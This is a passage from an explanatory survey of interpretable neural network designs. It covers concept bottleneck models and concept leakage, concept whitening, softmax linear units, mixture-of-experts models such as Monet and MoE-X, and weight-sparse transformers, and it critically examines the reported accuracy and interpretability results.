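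The training scheme affected how much the corrections helped. When the researchers corrected all ten concepts, the independent bottleneck became the most accurate, because its f had learned from true values. In a joint bottleneck with λ = 0.01, however, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, evidently because its units had learned to represent something other than the concepts they were named after.

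On the bird task, the joint network's concept scores had no upper or lower limit, so there was no obvious number for "yes", and the researchers used a value near the top of each unit's usual range. When they limited the scores to between 0 and 1, corrections worked better, but the share of misidentified birds before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The simulation also favoured the method, because the researchers assumed that people never make mistakes about attributes and that all birds of a species share them.

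### Concept whitening

A bottleneck forces the whole prediction through the named concepts. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) imposes a weaker constraint that can be applied to any middle layer. It assigns a few of the layer's axes to named concepts and leaves the others free.

Their module replaces the layer's batch normalisation. It first subtracts the average activations μ from the layer's activations z and multiplies the result by a matrix W, chosen so that the outputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. This is called whitening. A whitened layer remains whitened after any rotation Q, so the module computes

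QᵀW(z − μ)

and training can choose Q freely. In unsupervised learning, the same freedom to rotate makes the true factors impossible to identify. Chen and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the rotation. They pick the Q for which pictures of an aeroplane activate the first axis as strongly as possible, pictures of a bed the second, and so on. Training alternates between improving the classification and, every twentieth batch, adjusting Q. The concept examples can come from a separate data set, so nobody has to label concepts in the main one.

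Chen and colleagues added the module to networks already trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, then trained the networks for one more pass over the data. They used three concepts at a time, all everyday objects.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

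These figures average over different positions of the module. Its depth had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on clarity. In ResNet18, accuracy was 53.9% with the module in the second layer, 54.0% in the fourth to tenth, and 53.5% in the sixteenth. Chen and colleagues measured clarity by the AUC, here the probability that a picture of the concept activates its axis more than a picture without it. A random axis would score 0.5. Between the second and sixteenth layers, the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.99 for "airplane" and from 0.69 to 0.91 for "bed". In the second layer, which is too early in the network to recognise an aeroplane, the "airplane" axis responded mainly to white or grey objects on a blue background.

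Accuracy falls by at most one point even for the last of these layers, but the constraint is also slight. The main experiments matched only three of that layer's 512 axes to labelled concepts. The other 509 are unconstrained, and nothing requires the network to use the three that were matched. In a further test on skin lesions, scrambling the axis for patients under 20 had almost no effect on the prediction. Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, but nine is still under 2% of the layer's axes.

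### How a concept can carry more than its name

Both methods depend on the named unit encoding only the concept it is named after. Suppose a bottleneck has to distinguish four equally common species using a single concept, black wings. Crows and ravens have them, while sparrows and robins do not. The true label narrows four species down to two, so a predictor given only this label can be right half the time. But the unit outputs a score between 0 and 1. If it gives crows 0.95, ravens 0.80, sparrows 0.20 and robins 0.05, it classifies every bird's wings correctly, but the final layer can also use the score to identify all four species.

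This is concept leakage. A test of concept accuracy would not detect it, because every score is on the correct side of 0.5. It would also mislead a user who confirms that a raven has black wings by setting the score to 1, because the network would then change its answer to crow.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case. A network recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts covers. The network can then learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly also change the network's estimate of the spread.

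Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in the knee networks by giving each one a single concept instead of ten. The table shows the range of errors across the ten possible concepts.

| Basis of the prediction | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
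| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

Predicting from the true value of one concept gave an error of 0.80, while a joint bottleneck with only that concept had an error of 0.44, as good as Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which used no concepts. The bottleneck's single unit was encoding most of the network's information about the knee.

Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that training the two parts independently may be the only safe scheme. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak too, even though g learns its concepts before the final task plays any part. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false and a predictor using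 the true concepts could only guess. The sequential bottleneck was still right 69% of the time, because a soft score for "is a four" reflects how much a picture resembles a four, and this differs between, say, a nine and a zero.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether adding an unlabelled unit would keep extra information out of the labelled ones. In their artificial task, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the network received labels for only two of the concepts. A predictor given the true values of those two can be right 75% of the time, because they determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise it has to guess. A joint bottleneck with two units was right more than 90% of the time, so those units also carried information about the third concept. When the researchers added a third, unlabelled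 unit, it did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the labelled units still carried information about it.

Concept whitening did not prevent leakage either. In a network that sorted digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of three concepts from any of the axes. Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. The alignment also constrains only a single number summarising each axis, which in an image layer is a whole map of activations.

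### Meaningless concepts that predict well

If soft scores carry so much extra information, the names of the concepts may hardly matter. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with random concepts. They cut the space of possible images in two at random and labelled every image on one side "yes". They trained sequential bottlenecks on these labels to predict whether a digit was even, and compared soft scores with yes-or-no values.

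| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no answers | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. Even predictions from the yes-or-no answers were far better than chance, because many answers to arbitrary questions can together narrow down what a picture shows. Parisini and colleagues say that a hard bottleneck, which passes on only yes or no and trains its two parts independently, by definition cannot leak. This is compatible with the result above, because a hard bottleneck adds no information beyond its concepts, but a large enough set of concepts can carry a lot of information, whether or not the set means anything to a person.

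Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a stronger result for the common design in which a frozen network produces d numbers, a concept layer forms k weighted sums of them, and a linear layer makes the prediction. Suppose the concept layer's weights are random. If k is at least d, the sums are enough to recover the d original numbers, so the final layer can reproduce any linear classifier that used those numbers directly. Rotating a layer need not change a network's predictions for the same reason. If k is smaller than d, their upper bound on the expected squared error is proportional to 1 − k/d, so it shrinks as concepts are added.

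To make accuracy more informative, Srivastava and colleagues limited the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class, which they call the number of effective concepts. They compared their method with the earlier LF-CBM and with a layer of random weights. The classifier could choose from 512 random units for the bird dataset and 4,096 for ImageNet.

| Concept layer | Birds, 5 concepts per class | Birds, average for 5 to 30 | ImageNet, 5 concepts per class | ImageNet, average for 5 to 30 |
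|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 68.9% | 73.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |
| LF-CBM | 53.5% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

The limit clearly separates named concepts from random ones on ImageNet, but it works less well on birds, where random units outperformed LF-CBM and came within seven points of VLG-CBM even with five concepts per species. Five concepts are easier to check than 500, but a small number does not guarantee that each concept matches its name.

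### What remains of "no accuracy loss"

A bottleneck can match an ordinary network's accuracy even when the named concepts are not enough for the task, because the concept scores may also carry other information. In an artificial example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a direct classifier was right 99.3% of the time and a sequential bottleneck 95.9%, but a predictor given the true concepts was right only 74.5% of the time. Most of the original information had passed through the concept layer, slightly distorted. When the researchers squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, which distorted the information more, the bottleneck's accuracy fell to 89.5%.

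The independent bottleneck gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost, because its f never learns to exploit extra information in g's scores. On knees, its error was 0.435, against 0.441 for the ordinary network, so Koh and colleagues' result there still stands. On birds, however, it was 6.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Joint training recovered 4.1 of those points by letting the concepts change to suit the task. Some of that recovery may come from harmless changes, such as a better division of effort between attributes, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of leakage.

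In recent work, Parisini and colleagues try to measure leakage directly by comparing the information in a predicted concept with the information in its true value. Excess information about the final label is concepts-task leakage, which comes to one bit in the example of the four birds, and excess information about other concepts is interconcept leakage. In their experiments, these two scores were better than earlier measures at predicting how well networks responded to corrections. The researchers trace leakage to several causes, including missing concepts, too little weight on the concept loss, and a final layer too simple to combine the true concepts correctly.

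*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures how much more accurately the label can be predicted from the learned concepts than from the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the label and adding the others in order. It gives the example of a network that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helped it to recognise men.

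Such scores need careful interpretation because information is hard to estimate from a limited sample. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used to estimate it. They validated the measure mainly on synthetic data.

### Richer concepts and side routes

Concept embeddings replace each concept's single score with a list of numbers. The network produces one list representing the concept's presence and another representing its absence, then mixes them according to the probability that the concept is present. The final layer receives the mixed lists, so with 16 numbers per list, 112 bird attributes give it 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Parisini and colleagues report that these models often match ordinary networks, and that a person can still correct a concept by switching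 from one list to the other. But they argue that the design favours accuracy over interpretability, because training only requires the lists to predict their concept, so they can also hold a lot of other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that concept embedding models may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares the leakage of four designs, using one training run of each:

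| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM, a probabilistic variant | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM, an energy-based variant | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embeddings leaked about twice as much as the plain bottleneck. ECBM's leakage score was close to zero because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

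A residual channel gives the final layer a second, unlabelled input for what the concepts miss. The prediction becomes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) can carry any information in the picture. Accuracy then no longer depends on having a complete set of concepts, and researchers can measure how much of the prediction comes from the unlabelled input. Koh and colleagues considered this option but pointed out that the channel may also carry information about wing colour, so correcting the wing-colour unit would no longer show what wing colour contributes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such channels as a direct route for leakage.

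### Concepts named by a language model

Other methods, such as LF-CBM, don't need people to label concepts by hand, which makes bottlenecks possible on ImageNet. They use a language model to list visual features of each class, then a model trained on pictures and captions to score how well each feature fits a picture. The concepts are less reliable, though. Srivastava and colleagues found that LF-CBM's concepts included "loud music", which no photograph can show, and that predicted concepts often did not match the picture.

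Showing a user only the most important concepts can also mislead. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of LF-CBM's predictions changed. The figures for two other methods were 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, because its training had already limited it to about five weights per species.

VLG-CBM uses an object detector to check whether each listed feature appears in a picture, and discards features that the detector never finds. This should make the concepts more accurate, but the detector searches only for features on the list for the picture's own class. If "black wings" is on the list for crows but not for ravens, every raven is labelled as lacking black wings. The concept labels therefore contain some information about the class, which a unit can learn even without leakage during training.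 Srivastava and colleagues mainly compare VLG-CBM with other bottlenecks, so their results do not show how much accuracy it loses compared with an ordinary network.

### Bottlenecks in language models

Many of these methods add the concept layer on top of an already trained network. This saves training but leaves the earlier layers as hard to interpret as before. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds such a layer to trained language models, first to classify texts and then to generate them.

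For classification, they asked ChatGPT for concepts that fit each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and automatically scored each text by its similarity to each concept. They then trained the concept layer to match these scores, and a linear layer to predict the class. The table compares the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa with that of the bottleneck before and after adjusting the concept scores.

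| Texts | Ordinary model | Bottleneck | Bottleneck, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News (AGnews) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

Without the adjustment, the bottleneck lost between 0.9 and 5.0 points. The adjustment recovers nearly all of this, but it uses each training text's correct label to set the score of every concept from a different class to zero. A positive review that complains about the prices therefore gets a score of zero for "overpriced". Sun and colleagues describe this as correcting faulty scores, and some surely were faulty. But it also changes what the unit learns, from "mentions high prices" to something closer to "mentions high prices and is negative". The claim that the bottleneck matches an ordinary model depends on this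 change.

The units still kept much of their meaning. Human raters scored how well the units matched the texts that activated them at an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a combination of two earlier methods. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, the classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices.

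Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore gave Llama3-8B a residual channel next to its concept layer. To stop the channel from duplicating the concepts, they trained a small classifier to detect concepts in it, and trained the channel to make that classifier fail. The concept units then controlled the model's output more effectively. When they turned up the unit for one news topic, such as sport, the model wrote about that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training.

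Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the generated text by having the original Llama3-8B score its perplexity, which is lower when each word is easier to predict. The bottleneck model scored worse than an ordinary fine-tuned model on Yelp reviews (13.0 against 6.6), film reviews (116 against 85) and news (18.3 against 12.5), but better on encyclopedia topics (37.6 against 41.5). Sun and colleagues consider these results similar, since text that is not fluent can score around 500. But the doubling on Yelp is a large change by the standards of language modelling. It can't be converted into a compute multiplier, because the scores measure text the models wrote rather than how well they predict real text.

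These models also had very few labelled concepts, only the two to fourteen classes of each data set, so almost all the other information needed to choose the next word had to pass through the unlabelled channel. Labelling more of that information takes far more concepts, as in Steerling-8B, a language model trained with a concept layer.

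## Language models with sparser neurons and many small experts

Other researchers have tried to make language models readable without the list of concepts that Sun and colleagues use. They change the network's design so that ordinary training produces more neurons with a single meaning.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Polysemantic neurons seem to be especially common in the feed-forward layers, so the new designs change those layers.

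### Softmax linear units

An ordinary feed-forward neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x and then outputs roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a factor that depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

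To compute the softmax, the network raises e to the power of each neuron's x and divides each result by the sum of all the results. These factors add up to 1, so when one neuron's x is much larger than the others, its factor makes up most of the total and the other factors are small.

Suppose a layer has eight neurons. One feature activates a single neuron at 4, and another activates four neurons at 2 each. Both activation vectors have a Euclidean length of 4.

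| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | 4, and 0 elsewhere | 2 on each, and 0 elsewhere |
| After SoLU | 3.55, and 0 elsewhere | 0.44 on each, and 0 elsewhere |
| After normalisation | 2.65, and −0.38 elsewhere | 1 on each, and −1 elsewhere |

The first feature keeps 89% of its strength and the second keeps only 22%. This difference pushes training toward storing a feature in one neuron.

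In early experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The drop in performance was worse for larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed it by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. This step subtracts the layer's average from every activation and divides the result by the standard deviation, so every list of activations has the same overall size.

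The researchers had added the normalisation to help with training, but came to believe that it works partly by undoing what SoLU does. In the example, normalisation makes the spread-out feature as strong as the other one again. Normalisation also cancels any factor that all the neurons share, so the sum in the softmax has no effect on the model's output, and a network that used x × eˣ instead would make identical predictions. Only the activations before normalisation, which the researchers examined, would differ.

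### More readable neurons at almost no cost

With normalisation, SoLU has little effect on overall performance or training speed. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and one without, ranging from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Every SoLU model had the loss expected of an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. SoLU models did better on arithmetic and worse on trivia questions, with no consistent difference overall. Training was less than 1% slower with SoLU.

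To measure clarity, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading roughly twenty passages that activated it strongly. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer model, 33% and 42% passed. With 60 neurons in each group, this nine-point gap is only about one standard error, so it could be chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. It scored about halfway between the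 ordinary and SoLU models, so some of the improvement seems to come from the normalisation.

With the SoLU models, the group could understand neurons in the earliest layers, where it had made almost no progress before. Three of these neurons respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. In a middle layer, the group found a neuron that responds to numbers only when they give a count of people.

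### Features that survive in weak activations

Elhage and colleagues worried that they had made some features clearer by hiding others. On their account, features stored in single neurons dominate a SoLU layer's activations whenever they are present, while features spread over many neurons produce only weak activations that are easy to overlook. Normalisation scales these weak activations up again when nothing stronger is active.

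As a check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages that activated a neuron for the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and covered one neuron, and the researcher knew which passages were which. But the result agrees with the group's impression of many other neurons. It would also explain why performance recovered, because the model could use superposition again.

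The raters could not have noticed this, because they looked only at strong activations taken before normalisation. The researchers later said, in a note added to the paper, that they had become more pessimistic about the rating. A neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active, particularly if the design favours clear strong activations. So the rise from 35% to 60% is evidence that more neurons have a recognisable main meaning, but not that they have only one.

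### Why cross-entropy can favour a shared neuron

After *Toy Models of Superposition*, many of the same researchers tried to prevent superposition by making activations sparser during training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, individual neurons were still polysemantic.

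They traced the problem to the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines which of four tokens comes next. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. The table gives the best average loss for three ways of using the neuron, with the squared error for comparison.

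| Neuron fires on | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Any of the four | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A only | A | B, C or D | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A or B | A or B | C or D | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

A neuron reserved for A makes the prediction certain a quarter of the time but leaves three possibilities otherwise. A neuron shared by A and B always leaves two, which gives a lower cross-entropy. So the network does better with a polysemantic neuron, even though superposition is impossible here.

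The result depends on how common the features are. In this example, the neuron lowers the loss by the amount of information in its on/off state, which is greatest when it is on half the time. If A occurs in 70% of texts and the others in 10% each, the dedicated neuron gives a loss of 0.33, against 0.44 for a shared one. The losses are equal when A occurs in 40% of texts and the others share the rest equally. Few features of real text are that common, so by this argument sharing is better for most of them.

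The example also depends on having too few neurons. With three neurons, a different neuron could fire for each of A, B and C, and none would fire for D. This would give zero loss, the lowest possible. The example shows that preventing superposition does not guarantee clear neurons when a layer has fewer neurons than useful features. It does not show that most neurons can't be clear, or how much performance a real network would lose if every neuron had to have one meaning.

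Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot produce language models whose neurons are all monosemantic. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are trained on squared error. In the example, the dedicated neuron and the shared one give the same squared error.

### Monet and its 262,144 experts

If the problem is too few neurons, a wider layer should help, and a mixture-of-experts model can widen a layer with little extra computation. It splits the feed-forward layer into blocks called experts, and a small router scores the experts for each token. Only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. If two of eight experts run, the layer has four times as many neurons as it uses for any one token.

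With only eight experts, each has to deal with a wide range of text. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built language models with 262,144 experts in every layer, hoping that each would specialise in one concept. Giving each expert its own weights would have required far too many weights, so they assembled the experts from shared parts. An expert has a bottom half, which reads the token's representation into a few neurons, and a top half, which writes the result back. Each layer stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves, and every pairing of the two is an expert, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144.

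The 1.4-billion-parameter model represents each token with 2,048 numbers, and each expert has 16 neurons. Separate experts would need about 17 billion weights per layer, while the shared halves need about 34 million. A second version, called vertical, splits each expert into left and right halves instead.

The router also works in two parts. It compares one half of the token's representation with 512 stored keys, one for each bottom half of an expert, and the other half with 512 keys for the top halves. It keeps the highest scores in each list and turns them into weights. An expert's weight is the product of the weights of its two halves, so a bottom half with a weight of 0.6 and a top half with a weight of 0.5 give an expert weight of 0.3. Because the weights multiply, the network can compute each bottom half once and reuse the result for all the experts that share it. Two extra loss terms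 train the router to use all the experts and to separate them clearly for each token.

Despite its many experts, Monet's layer is no wider relative to its representation than an ordinary transformer's. The experts share 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons, four for every number in the representation, which is the usual ratio in models such as GPT-2. Sharing neurons takes less memory than storing separate experts. It doesn't save computation compared with an ordinary model, because Monet computes all the neurons for every token and then gives most of them a weight of zero. At this size, Monet needs about 8% more operations than the baseline.

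That baseline uses the ordinary LLaMA design, and Park and colleagues trained it on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens. The table gives the average score on eight multiple-choice tests, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

| Parameters, ordinary / Monet | Examples | Ordinary | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | None | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
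| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | None | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | None | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| 770 million / 850 million | Five | 49.2% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | Five | 51.8% | 51.0% | 48.7% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | Five | 56.7% | 55.0% | 53.5% |

Park and colleagues call these results competitive. The better version of Monet scores 0.6 to 1.7 points below the ordinary model in every row of the table, although it has slightly more parameters. With five examples in the prompt, the gap is widest for the largest models.

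### Deleting what an expert knows

The evidence that Monet's experts are clear consists mainly of examples. One expert responds to the names of US states, another to "Bay" in "Bay Area", and a third to "Bay" in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well descriptions fit the experts in general.

They did test whether knowledge of different subjects is stored in different experts. In a version of Monet trained on computer code, they assigned an expert to a programming language if the router chose it at least twice as often for that language as for any other. They then deleted all the experts assigned to a language and measured how many programming problems the model could still solve within 100 attempts.

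| Language deleted | Change in that language, points | Average change in five others, points |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

The model clearly uses these experts, and mostly for the language they were assigned to. In OLMoE, a standard mixture-of-experts model, no expert met the same criterion for any of fourteen academic subjects. But the Python test removed more than 57,000 experts at once, so it can show that a large group of experts is specific to Python, but not that any single expert has only one meaning.

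### MoE-X and the chess test

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the number of experts small and tried to make the neurons inside them clearer. They first trained small transformers on written records of chess games. Neurons were clearer in wider layers and, up to a point, in layers with fewer neurons active at once. They therefore started from a mixture of experts, which is a wide layer in which most neurons are off.

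Their model, MoE-X, has two changes. The neurons inside each expert use ReLU, so many of them output exactly zero. And the router sends each token to the experts in which it expects the fewest neurons to fire. Counting them directly would mean running every expert, so it makes an estimate. It treats the weights in each expert as random draws from bell curves with the same averages and spreads as the real weights. The inputs to the expert's neurons then also follow a bell curve, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the expected number of active neurons is

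number of neurons × Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In an expert with 2,048 neurons, about 1,024 should fire if μ is zero and about 325 if μ is one standard deviation below zero. The estimate works well, with a correlation stronger than 0.95 between the router's scores and the actual sparsity. Because training also adjusts the weights behind the estimate, it makes the experts themselves sparser. The average number of active neurons fell from about 313 with an ordinary router to 166.

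Chess gives a clear standard for interpretability because the position of every piece is known. Yang and colleagues listed 768 facts, one for each kind of piece on each square. For the coverage score, they found the neuron that best detects each fact and averaged these neurons' F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of true cases a detector finds with how often its detections are right. For the reconstruction score, they redrew the board using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a fact, and compared the result with the real position.

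| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch, a standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are nearly equal, so the clearest model performed about as well in this test. SoLU and Monet, both designed to be readable, scored below the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts cannot specialise independently because their weights are products of shared scores.

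MoE-X's lead may be smaller than it looks because its layer has more neurons. All the models use about the same number of parameters for each token, but MoE-X has eight experts with 2,048 neurons each, 16,384 in total, while the ordinary model has 4,096. Both scores depend on finding good detectors anywhere in the layer, so a larger layer has more chances to contain one. The extra width may be a real advantage, but some of the additional matches could be accidental.

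MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained ordinary model. When the researchers trained it from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of an ordinary model they had trained for longer. Its coverage was still higher, at 0.398 against 0.377. They argue that training from scratch is unfair to a mixture of experts, because each expert trains on only a fraction of the tokens.

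### MoE-X on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with GPT-2 models they trained on the same web pages. MoE-X predicted text better at both sizes and on all four test sets. The table shows the perplexity (lower is better) on two of them.

| Model | Parameters used per token | OpenWebText | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 22.8 | 44.4 |
| Switch, small | 180 million | 18.4 | 38.9 |
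| MoE-X, small | 180 million | 19.4 | 42.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354 million | 17.2 | 35.7 |
| Switch, medium | 555 million | 15.4 | 34.7 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555 million | 14.8 | 35.2 |

MoE-X uses about one and a half times as many parameters per token as GPT-2 and stores several times as many, so a better score than GPT-2's is weak evidence that clarity doesn't reduce accuracy. Switch is a fairer baseline because it has the same size and number of experts. MoE-X did worse than Switch in five of the eight comparisons and better in three. At the small size on OpenWebText, their losses differ by about 0.06. At the medium size, MoE-X's loss is lower by about 0.04.

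The researchers scored clarity by having Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, briefly describe what activates each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons. The same model then used each description to predict which of 200 new passages would activate that neuron. The small MoE-X did about as well on this test as features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from GPT-2, and the medium one did better. Unlike the ratings of SoLU, the test included weak activations as well as strong ones.

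### Experts in models built for efficiency

Developers now use mixtures of experts in most of the largest language models because this design takes less compute to run. If it also makes neurons clearer, it does so without reducing performance. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for this effect in twelve existing models, some with experts and some without.

They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, using between one and 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough, it is probably devoted to the concept. In models with experts, one neuron often detected a concept almost perfectly, while ordinary models usually needed several. OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token, had clearer neurons than an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven billion. The effect was also stronger in models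 that run a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%.

Probing was easier in the models with experts, however. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the router had already partly sorted the examples. They started with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but routing can upset that balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a probe that always predicts positive has an F1 score of 0.95. They also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives a model with thousands of experts many more chances to score well. The first problem affects the comparison between Qwen3 and Mixtral less, since both have routers, but the two models differ in much more than the share of experts they run.

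Herbst and colleagues also treat a whole expert as the unit to interpret. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts and concluded that each performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) disagree, arguing in *RouterInterp* that an expert handles a collection of fine-grained features that may be unrelated. They described each expert in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by the sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when the router will choose it. These descriptions were about 65% more accurate at detecting when an expert is chosen than descriptions based on which tokens it receives.

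Both groups could be partly right, because an expert can contain clear neurons and still serve several purposes as a whole. This is likely because developers usually train routers with a loss term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, so that all of them get used. If a model runs 6% of its experts on each token, each expert then handles about 6% of all tokens. Closing brackets in LaTeX are much rarer than that, so an expert that handles them must also handle many other tokens.

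## Transformers trained with most weights set to zero

A mixture of experts limits which neurons run on each token, but a neuron that runs still has a weight for every input. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a method that limits the connections instead. They trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs. They measured how much of the network a person would have to follow to understand one behaviour.

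### Why few connections discourage spreading

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. (It is unrelated to the residual channel of a concept bottleneck.) Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Each number is called a channel. In an ordinary model every neuron has a weight for every channel, so spreading a concept over many channels takes no extra weights.

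Suppose ten neurons use information about whether the current token is inside a string. If one channel carries this information, the neurons need ten nonzero weights to read it. If it is spread across four channels, they need 40. When the total number of nonzero weights is fixed, the extra 30 must be taken from other computations. Training therefore tends to put a concept on one channel and to use no more neurons for it than necessary.

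In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao explains how setting most weights to zero differs from keeping most neurons inactive. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means most features have no connection to most others. Setting most weights to zero guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the neurons and channels as the features. But it limits only the connections, so a channel with four connections can still have two unrelated meanings.

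### Training a network of mostly zeros

Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels, in a design close to GPT-2. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code generated by GPT-4 models.

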